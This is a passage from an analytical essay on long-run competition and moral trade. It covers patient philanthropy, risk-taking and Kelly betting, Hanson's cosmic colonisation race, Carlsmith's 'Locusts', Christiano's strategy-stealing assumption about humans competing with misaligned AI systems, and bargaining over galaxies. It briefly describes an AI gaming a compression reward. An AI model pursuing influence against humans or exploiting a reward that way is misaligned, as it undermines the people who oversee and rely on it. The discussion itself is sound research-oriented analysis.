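The law often requires such a schedule. According to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns CY2024* (2025), US private foundations that mainly make grants must distribute about 5% of their assets each year. The last column of the table shows the effect on someone competing with owners who spend 2%. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad's stronger claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and defends such laws as a limit on the power of foundations. But a payout rule for one kind of foundation doesn't stop private individuals from saving, and the rule can change. Whether patient owners could end up with everything also depends on whether the rest of society would allow it.

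A 1% tax on everyone's wealth wouldn't change when the patient owner overtakes the others, because it slows all owners' growth equally. A 1% tax on foundations alone would cut her advantage from 1.9 percentage points to 0.9 and increase the time she needs to overtake from 242 years to about 510. Similarly, the effect of expropriation on relative wealth depends on whether a conqueror takes everyone's property or only the large, conspicuous funds.

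*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests that long-lasting institutions might fail at about 0.5% a year, based on an estimate of how often nations cease to exist. At that rate, a fund has a 30% chance of lasting 242 years. A commenter on the post objects that many institutions have survived only by changing their values, citing the Catholic Church, which promotes quite different things today than it did in the eleventh century. A fund that survived this way would no longer serve its founder's aims. The comments also mention value drift of around 10% a year for individual donors, perhaps lower among the rich. If that rate persisted, the chance of keeping the same values for 242 years would be about one in a hundred billion.

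Founders can try to bind their successors. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* considers irrevocably giving money to independent foundations whose constitutions limit its use. That might slow drift considerably. But another comment on the discount-rate post argues that holding on to old values has disadvantages too, and compares it to sharks, which have changed little over time and have not come to dominate the world. An organisation that refuses to adapt may outlast its existing rivals but still lose to later ones.

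Long-lived endowments have a poor record. People who founded temples, monasteries and Islamic charitable trusts mostly meant them to last forever, and most are gone. The American lumber baron Wellington R. Burt left an estate that paid out little for nearly a century, but under its trustees it shrank from the equivalent of about $400 million to about $100 million, during a period of enormous economic growth.

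We may learn less about the next fund from these failures than we would from the same number of independent ones, because one conquest or revolution can destroy thousands of endowments together. If such an event comes once every 200 years on average, a trust has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years, however many trusts there are. A society that learned to prevent such events would improve the odds for all of them. Still, a fund that began with a billionth of the world's wealth and grew two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's would own half the world's wealth after about 1,040 years. Some religious institutions are older than that, and none has come close to owning that much. The forces that break up old fortunes have so far been strong enough to prevent it, so a forecast that wealth will move to patient owners needs a reason to expect those forces to weaken.

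### Whether selection favours risk-takers

Forethought predicts that people with diminishing values will trade away most of their resources. This prediction depends on those people's attitude to risk, which is separate from their patience. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* concludes that a low discount rate doesn't change how much risk an investor should take in theory, and favours risky investments only slightly in practice.

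Taking every favourable risk can be ruinous. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so someone who values money linearly stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, she has 6.2 times her original wealth on average, but only because she has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times as much. She has a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

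Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth, she would stake only 20% of her wealth each time. After six wins and four losses she would have 1.22 times her original wealth, and she could never lose it all. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey reports a related result for markets where investors follow different rules. If one investor has correct beliefs, divides her money among assets in proportion to the odds and saves at least as much as anyone else, she eventually owns everything. Someone with logarithmic utility would make these choices, so in this setting the winner has diminishing values.

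Risk-takers may do better as a group than as individuals. Suppose 1,000 linear owners each start with one unit of wealth and make separate bets. After ten rounds, about six have anything left, but those six together own about 6,200 units. A thousand owners following the Kelly rule would together have about 1,480. By round 20, though, there is less than a 4% chance that any linear owner still has money.

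Economists disagree about which part of this story applies to large economies. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley criticise an earlier argument that reckless traders can thrive as a group while each one fails, replying that with any fixed number of traders, the whole group's share vanishes given enough time. Massari finds that in sufficiently large economies, attitudes to risk can affect which groups survive, and that markets sometimes select against people with correct beliefs. The published paper, *Market selection in large economies* (2019), explains that a tiny trader's consumption can grow without limit even when the economy's total can't. The few lucky owners in the example show how this could happen. Blume and Easley's theorem that risk attitudes don't matter also assumes that a person's first small amounts of consumption are enormously valuable to her, which isn't true of someone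 with strictly linear values.

A linear owner can spread her stake across distant galaxies without lowering her expected return, but how much this protects her depends on whether the risks are independent. If she buys claims on 1,000 galaxies and each has a separate one-in-ten chance of yielding a galaxy, she can expect about 100 galaxies and is very unlikely to get fewer than 70. But if a single fact about physics or alien expansion decides whether all the claims succeed, she has a nine-in-ten chance of getting nothing. Forethought's inference is therefore reasonable for one round of purchases with independent risks, but much weaker if linear owners have to stake everything repeatedly or if all their claims could fail together.

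### Why patience is not altruism

Even if patient people came to own nearly everything, the result would depend on why they were patient. A selfish person who expects to live for a million years has good reason to save, and so do Bruno with his copies, the fanatics mentioned earlier, and someone who wants his family to rule for as long as possible. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that people with idiosyncratic values might come to control the world in this way, and that anyone who doesn't save leaves the future to those who do.

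Selection for patience doesn't change the proportions among equally patient people. Suppose altruists who discount at 0.1% own 1% of all wealth, other people who discount at 0.1% own 4%, and everyone else discounts at 2%. In the long run the altruists own a fifth of all wealth. Their share has grown twentyfold, but so has the share of the other patient owners, who are the people most likely to want the same galaxies as the altruists. If some of those owners discount a little less than the altruists, the altruists' share eventually shrinks again. The wealth of an owner who cares only about growth, and never spends on anything else, would eventually outgrow that of all the others.

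Altruism can also make people impatient. Someone who wants to relieve poverty today or prevent a catastrophe this century has good reason to spend now, even if this shrinks her share of wealth. The altruists who remain rich after several centuries would be those who left such problems to others, and their values might differ from those of altruists in general.

Christiano recognised that his argument did not settle what patient people would want. He guessed that if humanity's long-term preferences were combined through successful bargaining, the result would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He based this impression mostly on academics and intellectuals, who he admitted might not be typical. His guess also concerned what people today want for the long term, and several centuries of competition to save the most could leave a rather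 different group in charge.

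## Check whether some values lose in a contest for territory and power

Saving makes people richer only where others respect their property. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, and unless someone enforces claims to them, each will go to whoever arrives first and can hold it, regardless of what anyone would have paid for it. So before working out any trades, we need to know how much territory people would win in such a contest, and whether certain values would put them at a disadvantage.

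### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to colonise space. Colonists send "seeds", craft that can found a colony, to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows, builds more seeds and launches them at oases further out. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, that colonists have varied aims, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to pull ahead.

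Suppose a colony spends resources *R* on seeds that cost *C* each, and one seed in *A* survives the journey. The colony then founds *R*/(*CA*) new colonies on average. If colonies at the front founded more than one each on average, some could launch sooner or aim further, found slightly fewer colonies, and still pull ahead without dying out. The front therefore settles at the speed where each colony founds exactly one new colony on average, though it might launch a trillion seeds to do so.

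Colonists in this position would put almost any amount of resources into tougher seeds. If every light year is equally dangerous, making a seed twice as tough raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million. That is worth doing even if each seed then takes up to a million times as many resources to build.

Settlers who fall behind the frontier of settlement keep the aims that took their ancestors there, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He did not model property rights, cooperation between colonies, or slower settlers with other aims, who might make good use of the resources left behind.

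Competition could also change the competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that minds which give up play, art or even consciousness to save resources might displace minds that keep them. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this to a demanding employer who allows just enough holiday to keep staff productive, then stops allowing any once workers who need no rest are available.

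### Racing first and living well later

Both worries depend on how much people lose in a race by caring about anything besides winning, and that loss may be tiny. Suppose two civilisations ten light years apart begin to expand at the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill space with people who lead rich, happy lives. Like Ada in her contest with Bruno, the Eudaimonians can expand as the Locusts do, then start creating those lives when there is no space left to claim.

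Their probes then need to carry only one extra instruction about what to do afterwards. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build factories on arrival already stores a vast amount of information, so the instruction might add a billionth to it. Data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, so the addition might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind. Ordinary bad luck, such as a meteorite strike, would matter far more.

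But if the race lasts long enough, even a slightly faster side eventually surrounds the slower one and stops it from spreading further. The table shows what the slower side gets if the race ends at 10 billion light years and every place belongs to whoever reaches it first. It treats space as uniform and ignores cosmic expansion.

| Speed handicap | What the slower side gets |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | Almost exactly half of all space within reach |
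| One part in 2 billion | 31% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
| One part in a million | About an eight-billionth |
| 1% | A region about 1,000 light years across |

The Eudaimonians' plan works very well with a handicap of one in a trillion and fails completely with one in a million. Even when the plan works, the Locusts take half, so by Eudaimonian standards the future is about half as good as it would be without the Locusts.

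Cosmic expansion helps the Eudaimonians because it limits how long selection can act. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that probes can reach only those within some billions of light years. With no such limit, even a slight advantage would win the Locusts nearly everything. Digital copying also helps. Living things mutate, and a long race would favour any mutants that stopped caring about happy lives, but computers can compare spare copies of an instruction and correct the errors.

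Under this plan, the Eudaimonians lose more if they must burn resources they hoped to use in order to go faster. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the Locusts use up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians would have to do the same, since a 1% handicap is ruinous. But they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies, because there are no more to reach beyond them. Suppose that colonists reach the limit in equal stages and burn everything except what they reach in the last stage. Then 3% of the space survives with 100 stages, 27% with ten, and 88% with two.

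The number of stages therefore matters a lot, and it depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. *Space races* notes that Hanson's model has short hops, which give selection many generations to act on, while its own model of long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources. It may even be possible to launch probes to every reachable galaxy from a single solar system, in which case settlement would use up almost no resources.

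Hanson's later work is more favorable to the Eudaimonians. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) suggests that colonists at the front could leave a few settlers behind with almost no loss of speed. The settlers would develop the region and repel later arrivals, so for a long time their aims would determine what happened there. Selection acts only weakly against leaving settlers behind, so those aims could be almost anything. Hanson offered this tentatively, giving his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

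One objection to the plan is that it requires foresight and self-control over billions of years, because every generation has to behave like Locusts and then stop in time. Designers can probably build these traits into probes more easily than they could find them in people, but they have to get the design right before the probes leave.

The Eudaimonians also have to hold the territory they reach. If defending a star takes everything it produces, nothing is left for happy lives. The distances between stars make attacks harder, and a threatened civilisation could use its resources quickly instead of storing them. But it would then lose the gains from waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool, when the same energy could power more computation.

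The race might also involve a great deal of suffering. If the probes are conscious, each one that runs out of energy might feel something like starvation, and in Hanson's model nearly all of them fail. The best reply is that probes consist mainly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing, so the civilisations that follow would contain far more experience than the race. This is plausible, but it assumes that those civilisations will arise.

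### The strategy-stealing assumption

The Eudaimonians' plan is one case of a general idea that Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied to a contest between humans and AI systems with other aims. He assumes that whatever strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. The assumption's name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could copy the winning strategy.

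Christiano borrows a symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. If AI systems control 1% of all resources and humans control 99%, the humans can form 99 groups, each as strong as the AI systems. If every group copies what the AI systems do and does equally well, humans end up with 99% of the influence.

At best, copying preserves the share held by a minority with good aims, so any improvement has to come from trade. Christiano also points out that a minority can't always copy a majority's strategies, though a majority can copy a minority's. For instance, someone who does business only with people who share her values gains more from doing so if there are many of them.

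Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people want things besides long-run influence. If the AI systems put all their resources into gaining influence and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems' share rises from 1% to about 9%. This is the advantage of patience again, and Christiano thinks a majority might offset some of it, for example by taxing savers.

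In the discussion below the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes by their own standards and cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He thinks strategy-stealing should be treated as a goal rather than an assumption. Christiano's reply relies on AI assistants that would understand such strategies on people's behalf. People's ability to copy their rivals would then depend on building assistants they can trust.

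### Races that hurt everyone and handicaps that agreements can't remove

A race to settle space can be wasteful in the same way as an arms race, where both countries would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. A utilitarian and someone who wants to turn everything into paperclips would both prefer to keep galaxies intact. Since nobody wants the waste, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations would find a way to agree to stop it.

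Agreement does not help when one side's values give it an advantage. The Locusts don't mind burning a galaxy, so they have nothing to gain from a treaty against it. In the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith adds that this weakens everyone else's bargaining position, because they lose far more from the race than the Locusts do.

Several less exotic values could have a similar effect:

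- **Moral constraints.** Someone who won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies than someone who will. The most competitive political system might also depend on exploitation or terror. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal societies so far is weak evidence against this, because it covers only a century or so and few of the possible systems.
- **Vulnerable dependants.** People who want to keep biological humans alive have to protect them from engineered plagues and ruined ecosystems. Christiano notes that this could also work the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.
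- **Value drift.** Anyone who doesn't mind what their successors value can save the cost of controlling it.
- **Persuasion.** A simple creed such as "maximise the complexity of the universe" may spread more easily than subtle values. People with subtle values can't copy that advantage without giving up what they believe.
- **Incaution.** Someone who never asks whether a profitable strategy causes suffering will adopt it sooner. A comment on Carlsmith's talk adds that a race to launch the first probes would penalise anyone who wanted time to reflect.

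Tolerance can be a handicap too, even when both sides are equally strong and clever. Suppose the Moderates rate their own victory at 3 and the Zealots' victory at 2. The Zealots rate their own victory at 3 and the Moderates' at 0. Both rate the destruction of everything at 0. The Moderates move first, and each side in turn can wait, surrender or attack. An attack has a 60% chance of victory and otherwise destroys everything. If both sides wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

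Given the chance, the Zealots will attack, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 they expect from the coin. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the Moderates, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so they surrender. They could copy the Zealots' strategy, but they care too much about avoiding destruction to want to. Taylor's argument from symmetry doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that whatever one side loses the other gains.

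Carlsmith admits that his method is somewhat unfair, because he can choose the rival. Whatever values we pick, some other possible values will have an edge over them. There is also no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A handicap therefore matters only if people or selection are likely to produce rivals who would exploit it. Locust values are an extreme case, but Carlsmith thinks that selection gradually pushes towards them, because anyone who starts to value growth or power for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

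### Whether defence beats attack in space

How much a handicap matters also depends on whether people can keep what they have. Hanson expects defenders to have a natural advantage, because an invader has to carry everything across interstellar space while the defender can draw on all the resources of a developed star system. Conquest would therefore use up more resources than it gained. He is less sure about long-range weapons, which might take few resources but would destroy a star system without letting the attacker use it. That would deter an attacker who wanted the resources, but not one who only wanted the rival gone.

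Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, but he doesn't share their confidence. If they are wrong, everyone has to build weapons to keep pace with the Locusts. An arms-control treaty wouldn't help, because Locusts of this kind enjoy building weapons.

A commenter on the talk thinks that defence has the advantage with a probability of perhaps 80%, and infers that leaving Locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that Locusts take everything if attack is stronger and cause almost no loss if defence is. The second assumption is doubtful, because strong defence would prevent conquest but not a race for unclaimed space, and it makes arriving first more valuable. In the table of speed handicaps, every side can defend its territory perfectly, and Locusts who are 1% faster still get nearly all the space.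 The 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate only if Locusts can't gain much speed by burning resources.

Some dangers exist however resources are divided. Comments on the talk mention vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it deliberately, the owner of a single star system might be able to destroy all the others, and protecting them would require policing everywhere.

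### Whether competition produces values like ours

Optimists doubt that fierce competition leads to Locusts. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced all the others. The more common a species becomes, the more its rivals gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. A universe of competing minds might stay diverse for the same reason.

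Human kindness also emerged from harsh competition. Groups whose members help each other tend to defeat groups whose members don't. Because nobody can calculate the consequences of every theft or betrayal, people learn simple rules against them and teach the rules to their children. Competing AIs would face similar problems, so they might develop something like trust, fairness and friendship. On this view, a lack of competition is more worrying than competition, because a species under no pressure tends to drift at random, and most random changes are for the worse.

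The optimists accept that their argument holds only under certain conditions. Cooperation matters less if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. Agents that could read each other's minds might not need honesty as a virtue, because nobody could cheat. Agents clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them would not need a general rule against it.

Even where these conditions hold, the argument explains cooperation better than it explains goodness. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a universe containing only companies would have nobody in it to enjoy anything. Someone who cooperates only out of self-interest will stop when it no longer benefits them, and cares little about their partners in the meantime. People also cooperate mainly with those who have something to offer or could fight back. They treat other animals badly, which is a bad sign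 for anyone who is weak in the future.

What competition has produced so far also differs from what it would produce if it went on. Suppose a designer rewards an AI for finding better ways to compress data. The AI could do science, which finds patterns, but it would score far higher by scrambling endless strings of zeros and then unscrambling them. Friendship may likewise be a good competitive strategy for creatures like us but not the best one for a superintelligence.

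Carlsmith makes a similar point with three fish. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized one, which could give rise to a big one that would eat it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still have strong reason to stop the process before it produces the big one.

Carlsmith doesn't think a Locust world would have to be worthless. To win a race across the universe, its inhabitants would need advanced technology and great intelligence. If every mind that understands itself is conscious, they would be conscious too, though nobody knows enough about consciousness to be sure. Beauty seems less secure, because highly functional things, such as missiles, needn't be especially beautiful. In the interview, he adds that it might not be enough for superintelligent minds to recognise moral truths, because if acting on those truths were a disadvantage, selection would favour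 minds that ignored them. He thinks we shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly.

### Competition or control

If some people would win a race and ruin what they won, everyone else has a reason to stop them before they start. Christiano observes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a harmful minority, because it can prevent the harm instead. Carlsmith considers how people might do this, such as by banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or by limiting space settlement, population growth, new technology and weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

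Whoever had the power to enforce such limits might abuse it. Carlsmith's worst case is totalitarian rule, but he also worries about more ordinary failures, like those of guilds and monopolies that grow stagnant and incompetent while keeping newcomers out. Competition helps societies discover their mistakes, and our descendants will presumably find serious mistakes in today's morality. A government that ended competition to protect good values might also preserve those mistakes.

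Restricting competition might also fail. The enforcers would need to prevent harmful selection among their own officials and institutions as well as among their rivals, possibly for billions of years. If they met aliens who had never restricted competition, they would probably lose, though Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are within reach.

The word "locust" makes heavy-handed control sound more reasonable than it may be. In the interview, Carlsmith regrets using it, because it suggests a pest to exterminate. Real people would differ by degrees in how much they valued growth or power for its own sake, and he would like any grand bargain to include as many of them as possible. Even so, he concludes that the best futures would require considerable constraint on competition, at least from locust-like values. The commenter who favours defence by four to one wants serious precautions only if attack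 might be stronger, but nobody yet knows which is stronger, so that position also supports precautions for now.

People may not be able to wait until they know whether some values lose. Hanson points out that while the home system is still growing and inventing, it can send faster and better-armed ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are travelling away at high speed, threats and rewards from home arrive too late to influence them. Any limits on the race would therefore have to be in force before then. But a society that delayed all departures until it had chosen the right limits would already be exercising much of the control that Carlsmith fears.

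## Work out which trades would be made and who gains

Once we know roughly what each group would hold, we can work out what they would exchange. Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if it is "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". His main example is another deal between Victoria and Paul, the friends who disagree about meat. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help the global poor, but he eats meat because it's a bit more convenient. Victoria gives such charities about $100 a year. They agree that she will give them 1% of her income for as long as he is a vegetarian, and that either can end the deal at any time.

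Both think the deal improves the world, though neither has changed the other's mind. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. The deal works because each wants something the other can provide with little sacrifice.

People with opposite views on an issue can trade too, if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control group. If the two gifts would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can still work if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two gifts together to help their cause as much as a $500 gift to their own side would. Both should accept the deal if they think a dollar does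 more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as with their own campaigners.

Organisations and governments already make some trades of this kind. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon. In an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then.

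### Which deals both sides would accept

One point on Ord's graph of options represents the default, where the parties don't trade. The efficient options form the Pareto frontier. Parties who trade freely will accept only the points on the frontier that both prefer to the default, which rules out many efficient outcomes.

Sometimes no simple option is better than the default for both people. Ord imagines two people who usually spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects. They would get more done together, but each thinks helping with the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. Suppose each rates working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 16, and teaming up on the other's at 8. If they face this choice every week, they can alternate between the two projects and average 12 each.

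If they have only one Sunday, they can toss a coin, which is also worth 12 to each of them. Any lottery that gives each project more than a 25% chance is better for both than working alone. Or they could work on her project, and she could move some of her donations to his favourite charity. If she loses one point for every two he gains, giving up two points leaves her with 14 and him with 12, which is better for her than the coin toss and just as good for him.

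Lotteries would be especially useful to people who would get more than twice the value from twice the resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the greatest possible value, while a 50% chance of all matter is worth half in expectation. She would therefore rather fight an equal rival for everything than divide it. But if her rival values size in the same way, they could agree to a coin toss, which gives both the same odds as fighting without the damage.

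When groups are competing for power, the default may be a fight. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of taking control, and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting is worth 50 to each. They could instead compromise by letting the welfarists remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik guesses that each side might rate this at about 60. But if the welfarists had only a 10% chance of winning, the ecologists would refuse, because fighting would be worth 90 to them. Anything that makes a group less likely to win territory therefore also weakens its bargaining position.

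### Dividing a thousand galaxies

In Forethought's galaxy example, the majority keeps the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take the rest. MacAskill's summary of the argument, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives a similar case in which environmentalists keep the Earth. Whether bargaining would produce these divisions depends on who owns what and who sets the terms.

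Suppose there is one near galaxy and 999 distant ones. The majority owns 99% of each, and the minority owns the other 1%. Each group values owning everything at 1. The majority assigns 0.99 of that value to the near galaxy and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the distant ones. The minority values all 1,000 galaxies equally. Before any trade, the majority values its holdings at 0.99, and the minority values its holdings at 0.01.

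The minority would trade its hundredth of the near galaxy for anything more than a hundredth of a distant one. The majority values that hundredth of the near galaxy at 0.0099 and a whole distant galaxy at only about 0.00001, so it would give as many as 989 distant galaxies in exchange, which is all the distant space it owns. Any trade between these limits benefits both sides.

| Outcome | Minority's galaxies | Worth to minority | Worth to majority |
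|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Majority takes the whole gain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| Nash bargaining | 504.5 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Minority takes the whole gain, or a competitive market clears | 999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

If the majority can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the minority ends up with 10 galaxies. If the minority can make the offer instead, it ends up with 999. The minority also gets 999 in a market of many small buyers and sellers who take prices as given. As long as the minority's hundredth of the near space costs less than 989 distant galaxies, every member of the majority wants to exchange all her distant space for near space. The minority doesn't have enough near space for all of them, so the majority's members bid against each other until the price reaches 989.

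Nash bargaining again maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the majority gives the minority *x* distant galaxies, the majority's gain is proportional to 989.01 − *x* and the minority's to *x* − 0.01. The product is greatest halfway between 0.01 and 989.01, at *x* = 494.51, so the minority ends up with 504.5 galaxies. Multiplying either side's gains by a thousand wouldn't change this result, so Nash's method works without a common scale for how strongly people feel.

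In a footnote, Forethought suggests measuring a party's gain by the extra resources it would have needed to do equally well without trade. By this measure, each side gains the equivalent of 494.5 distant galaxies from the Nash deal. But the deal takes the minority from 1% to 50% of the best outcome by its own standards, and the majority only from 99% to 99.5%.

Patience can also affect the split. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers, and both lose something from delay. If the offers come quickly, the more patient person gets more, and their shares of the gain are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A minority that discounts at 0.1% a year would get about 95% of the gain from trading with a majority that discounts at 2%, and so would end up with about 952 galaxies.

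All three outcomes with trade in the table are efficient. If we knew only that the groups had bargained freely to an efficient outcome, we could infer that the majority owned the near galaxy. But the minority could own anywhere from 10 to all 999 of the distant galaxies, which for a total utilitarian is nearly the whole range between failure and success.

The result also depends on how much the majority values the near galaxy. If the majority puts 0.9 of its value there instead of 0.99, it will give up at most about 90 distant galaxies for the minority's hundredth of the near galaxy. The minority then gets 55 distant galaxies under Nash bargaining and can't get more than 100, even though the majority still cares mostly about the near galaxy.

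Rivals with linear values reduce the minority's share too, because they want the same distant galaxies. If ten such groups each own 1% of every galaxy, a competitive market leaves each with about 100 galaxies instead of 999.

If the minority starts with 1% of the distant galaxies and no part of the near one, the groups don't trade, because the minority has only distant space to offer and wants only distant space. It keeps its 9.99 galaxies, and this outcome is also efficient. A minority can have something to bargain with even without legal title. If the groups would otherwise fight for everything and the minority had a 1% chance of winning, their prospects would be worth 0.99 and 0.01, as in the table, and the minority could again get anything from 10 galaxies to 999.

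People outside the deal may also gain or lose. A third group might find the utilitarians' plans for the distant galaxies abhorrent and regret a trade that both parties welcomed. Ord thinks such losses are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits of moral trade if people of all views take part, because many trades will also please outsiders. That argument relies on there being many trades, so it is less reassuring when a single deal settles the use of 999 galaxies.

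### Why linear values leave less to trade

The majority would accept little in exchange for distant space because it has little use for it. Two groups with linear values, by contrast, both want as much space as they can get. If neither cares where its galaxies are or when it gets them, they have few reasons to trade. And if each owns half of everything, each already has half the value of the best outcome by its own standards, so no deal can do more than double that value.

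To get close to double, the groups need a hybrid good, a single use of resources that satisfies both. Forethought's example is a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. If each group rates this society at 90% of its own ideal, using all their resources for it gives each 0.9, instead of the 0.5 each would get by splitting the resources. If each rates it at 40%, splitting is better. Forethought's essay on moral public goods points out that a hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal for 100 different value systems, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

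Groups can also gain from trade if they need different materials. Tomasik imagines that paperclip makers need planets for their iron and carbon, while people who want to run happy simulations need stars for energy. Suppose each group owns half of both, and would get 90% of its maximum value from owning all of the material it needs most. If they swap completely, each group goes from 50% to 90% of its maximum value.

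When one group is much smaller, a hybrid good could help it far more. Suppose a linear majority owns 990 of 1,000 galaxies and a linear minority owns the other ten. The minority offers to use its galaxies as the majority wishes if the majority makes a small change everywhere. The change lowers each galaxy's value to the majority by 0.5% but makes each galaxy 20% as good as the minority's ideal. The majority then has the equivalent of 995 galaxies instead of 990, and the minority has 200 instead of ten. Forethought suggests that, similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it by giving up very little, a minority that does care could secure large improvements through trade.

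This works only if the majority loses less than 1% of the value of its galaxies from the change. Forethought doubts that linear views would often be this compatible, because the best use of a galaxy on each view is probably very specific. People who want as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy might fill a galaxy with minds that only feel pleasure, and making any room for wisdom would then greatly reduce the amount of pleasure.

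Groups with similar values may gain the least from trading with each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both want to devote resources to worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods with the same act, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Either might gain more by trading with Claudia, for instance by worshipping in a way that leaves a forest intact. Likewise, a total utilitarian might gain more by trading with a conservationist than with another utilitarian who has a different theory of happiness.

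Pelc describes a related problem in politics. When opinions on guns, diet and climate all follow party lines, it is much harder to find an issue that one person cares about and the other doesn't mind conceding. If each person instead cared only about one issue of their own, and nothing got in the way of trading, they could all get everyone else's cooperation on that issue and be as satisfied as if they agreed about everything. Concentrated power could also leave fewer trades to make, because it probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out.

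### Trust

Ord thinks factual trust, his term for confidence that the other side is keeping its promise, is harder to establish in moral trade than when buying groceries. People often have to keep their side of a moral trade for many years, out of each other's sight. Checks help because either person can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Victoria could show Paul her donation receipts each year, and if both expect the deal to last, neither wants to lose it for what they would gain by cheating for one year.

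A person's moral theory can also make her more or less trustworthy. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong makes a reliable partner. But if Victoria judged acts only by their consequences, and nobody would ever find out, she might think it right to keep her 1% and spend it on animals.

Counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same without a deal, is even harder to establish. Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat next year anyway, and the longer the deal lasts, the harder it is to tell. If moral trade became common, some people might also misbehave so that others would pay them to stop. Ord thinks this could use up a significant part of the gains from trade in some areas.

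These problems are much smaller when people swap galaxies. The majority would obviously not give away 989 galaxies for nothing, and ownership is fairly easy to check. But if the utilitarians pay another owner not to create miserable minds in his galaxy, they have to watch what he does there, and they can't be sure he ever meant to create any.

### Private information

People also have a reason to misstate how much they want something. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 70 for a planet and the seller would accept anything above 40. The buyer will be honest about her limit if what she says doesn't affect the price, so she should pay 40, the seller's limit. For the same reason, the seller should receive 70, the buyer's limit. Someone else would have to contribute the missing 30, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

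The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules gets around this problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) states the result for cases where both sides have private information and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them. In those cases, no mechanism is always efficient if both sides must take part willingly and nobody subsidises them.

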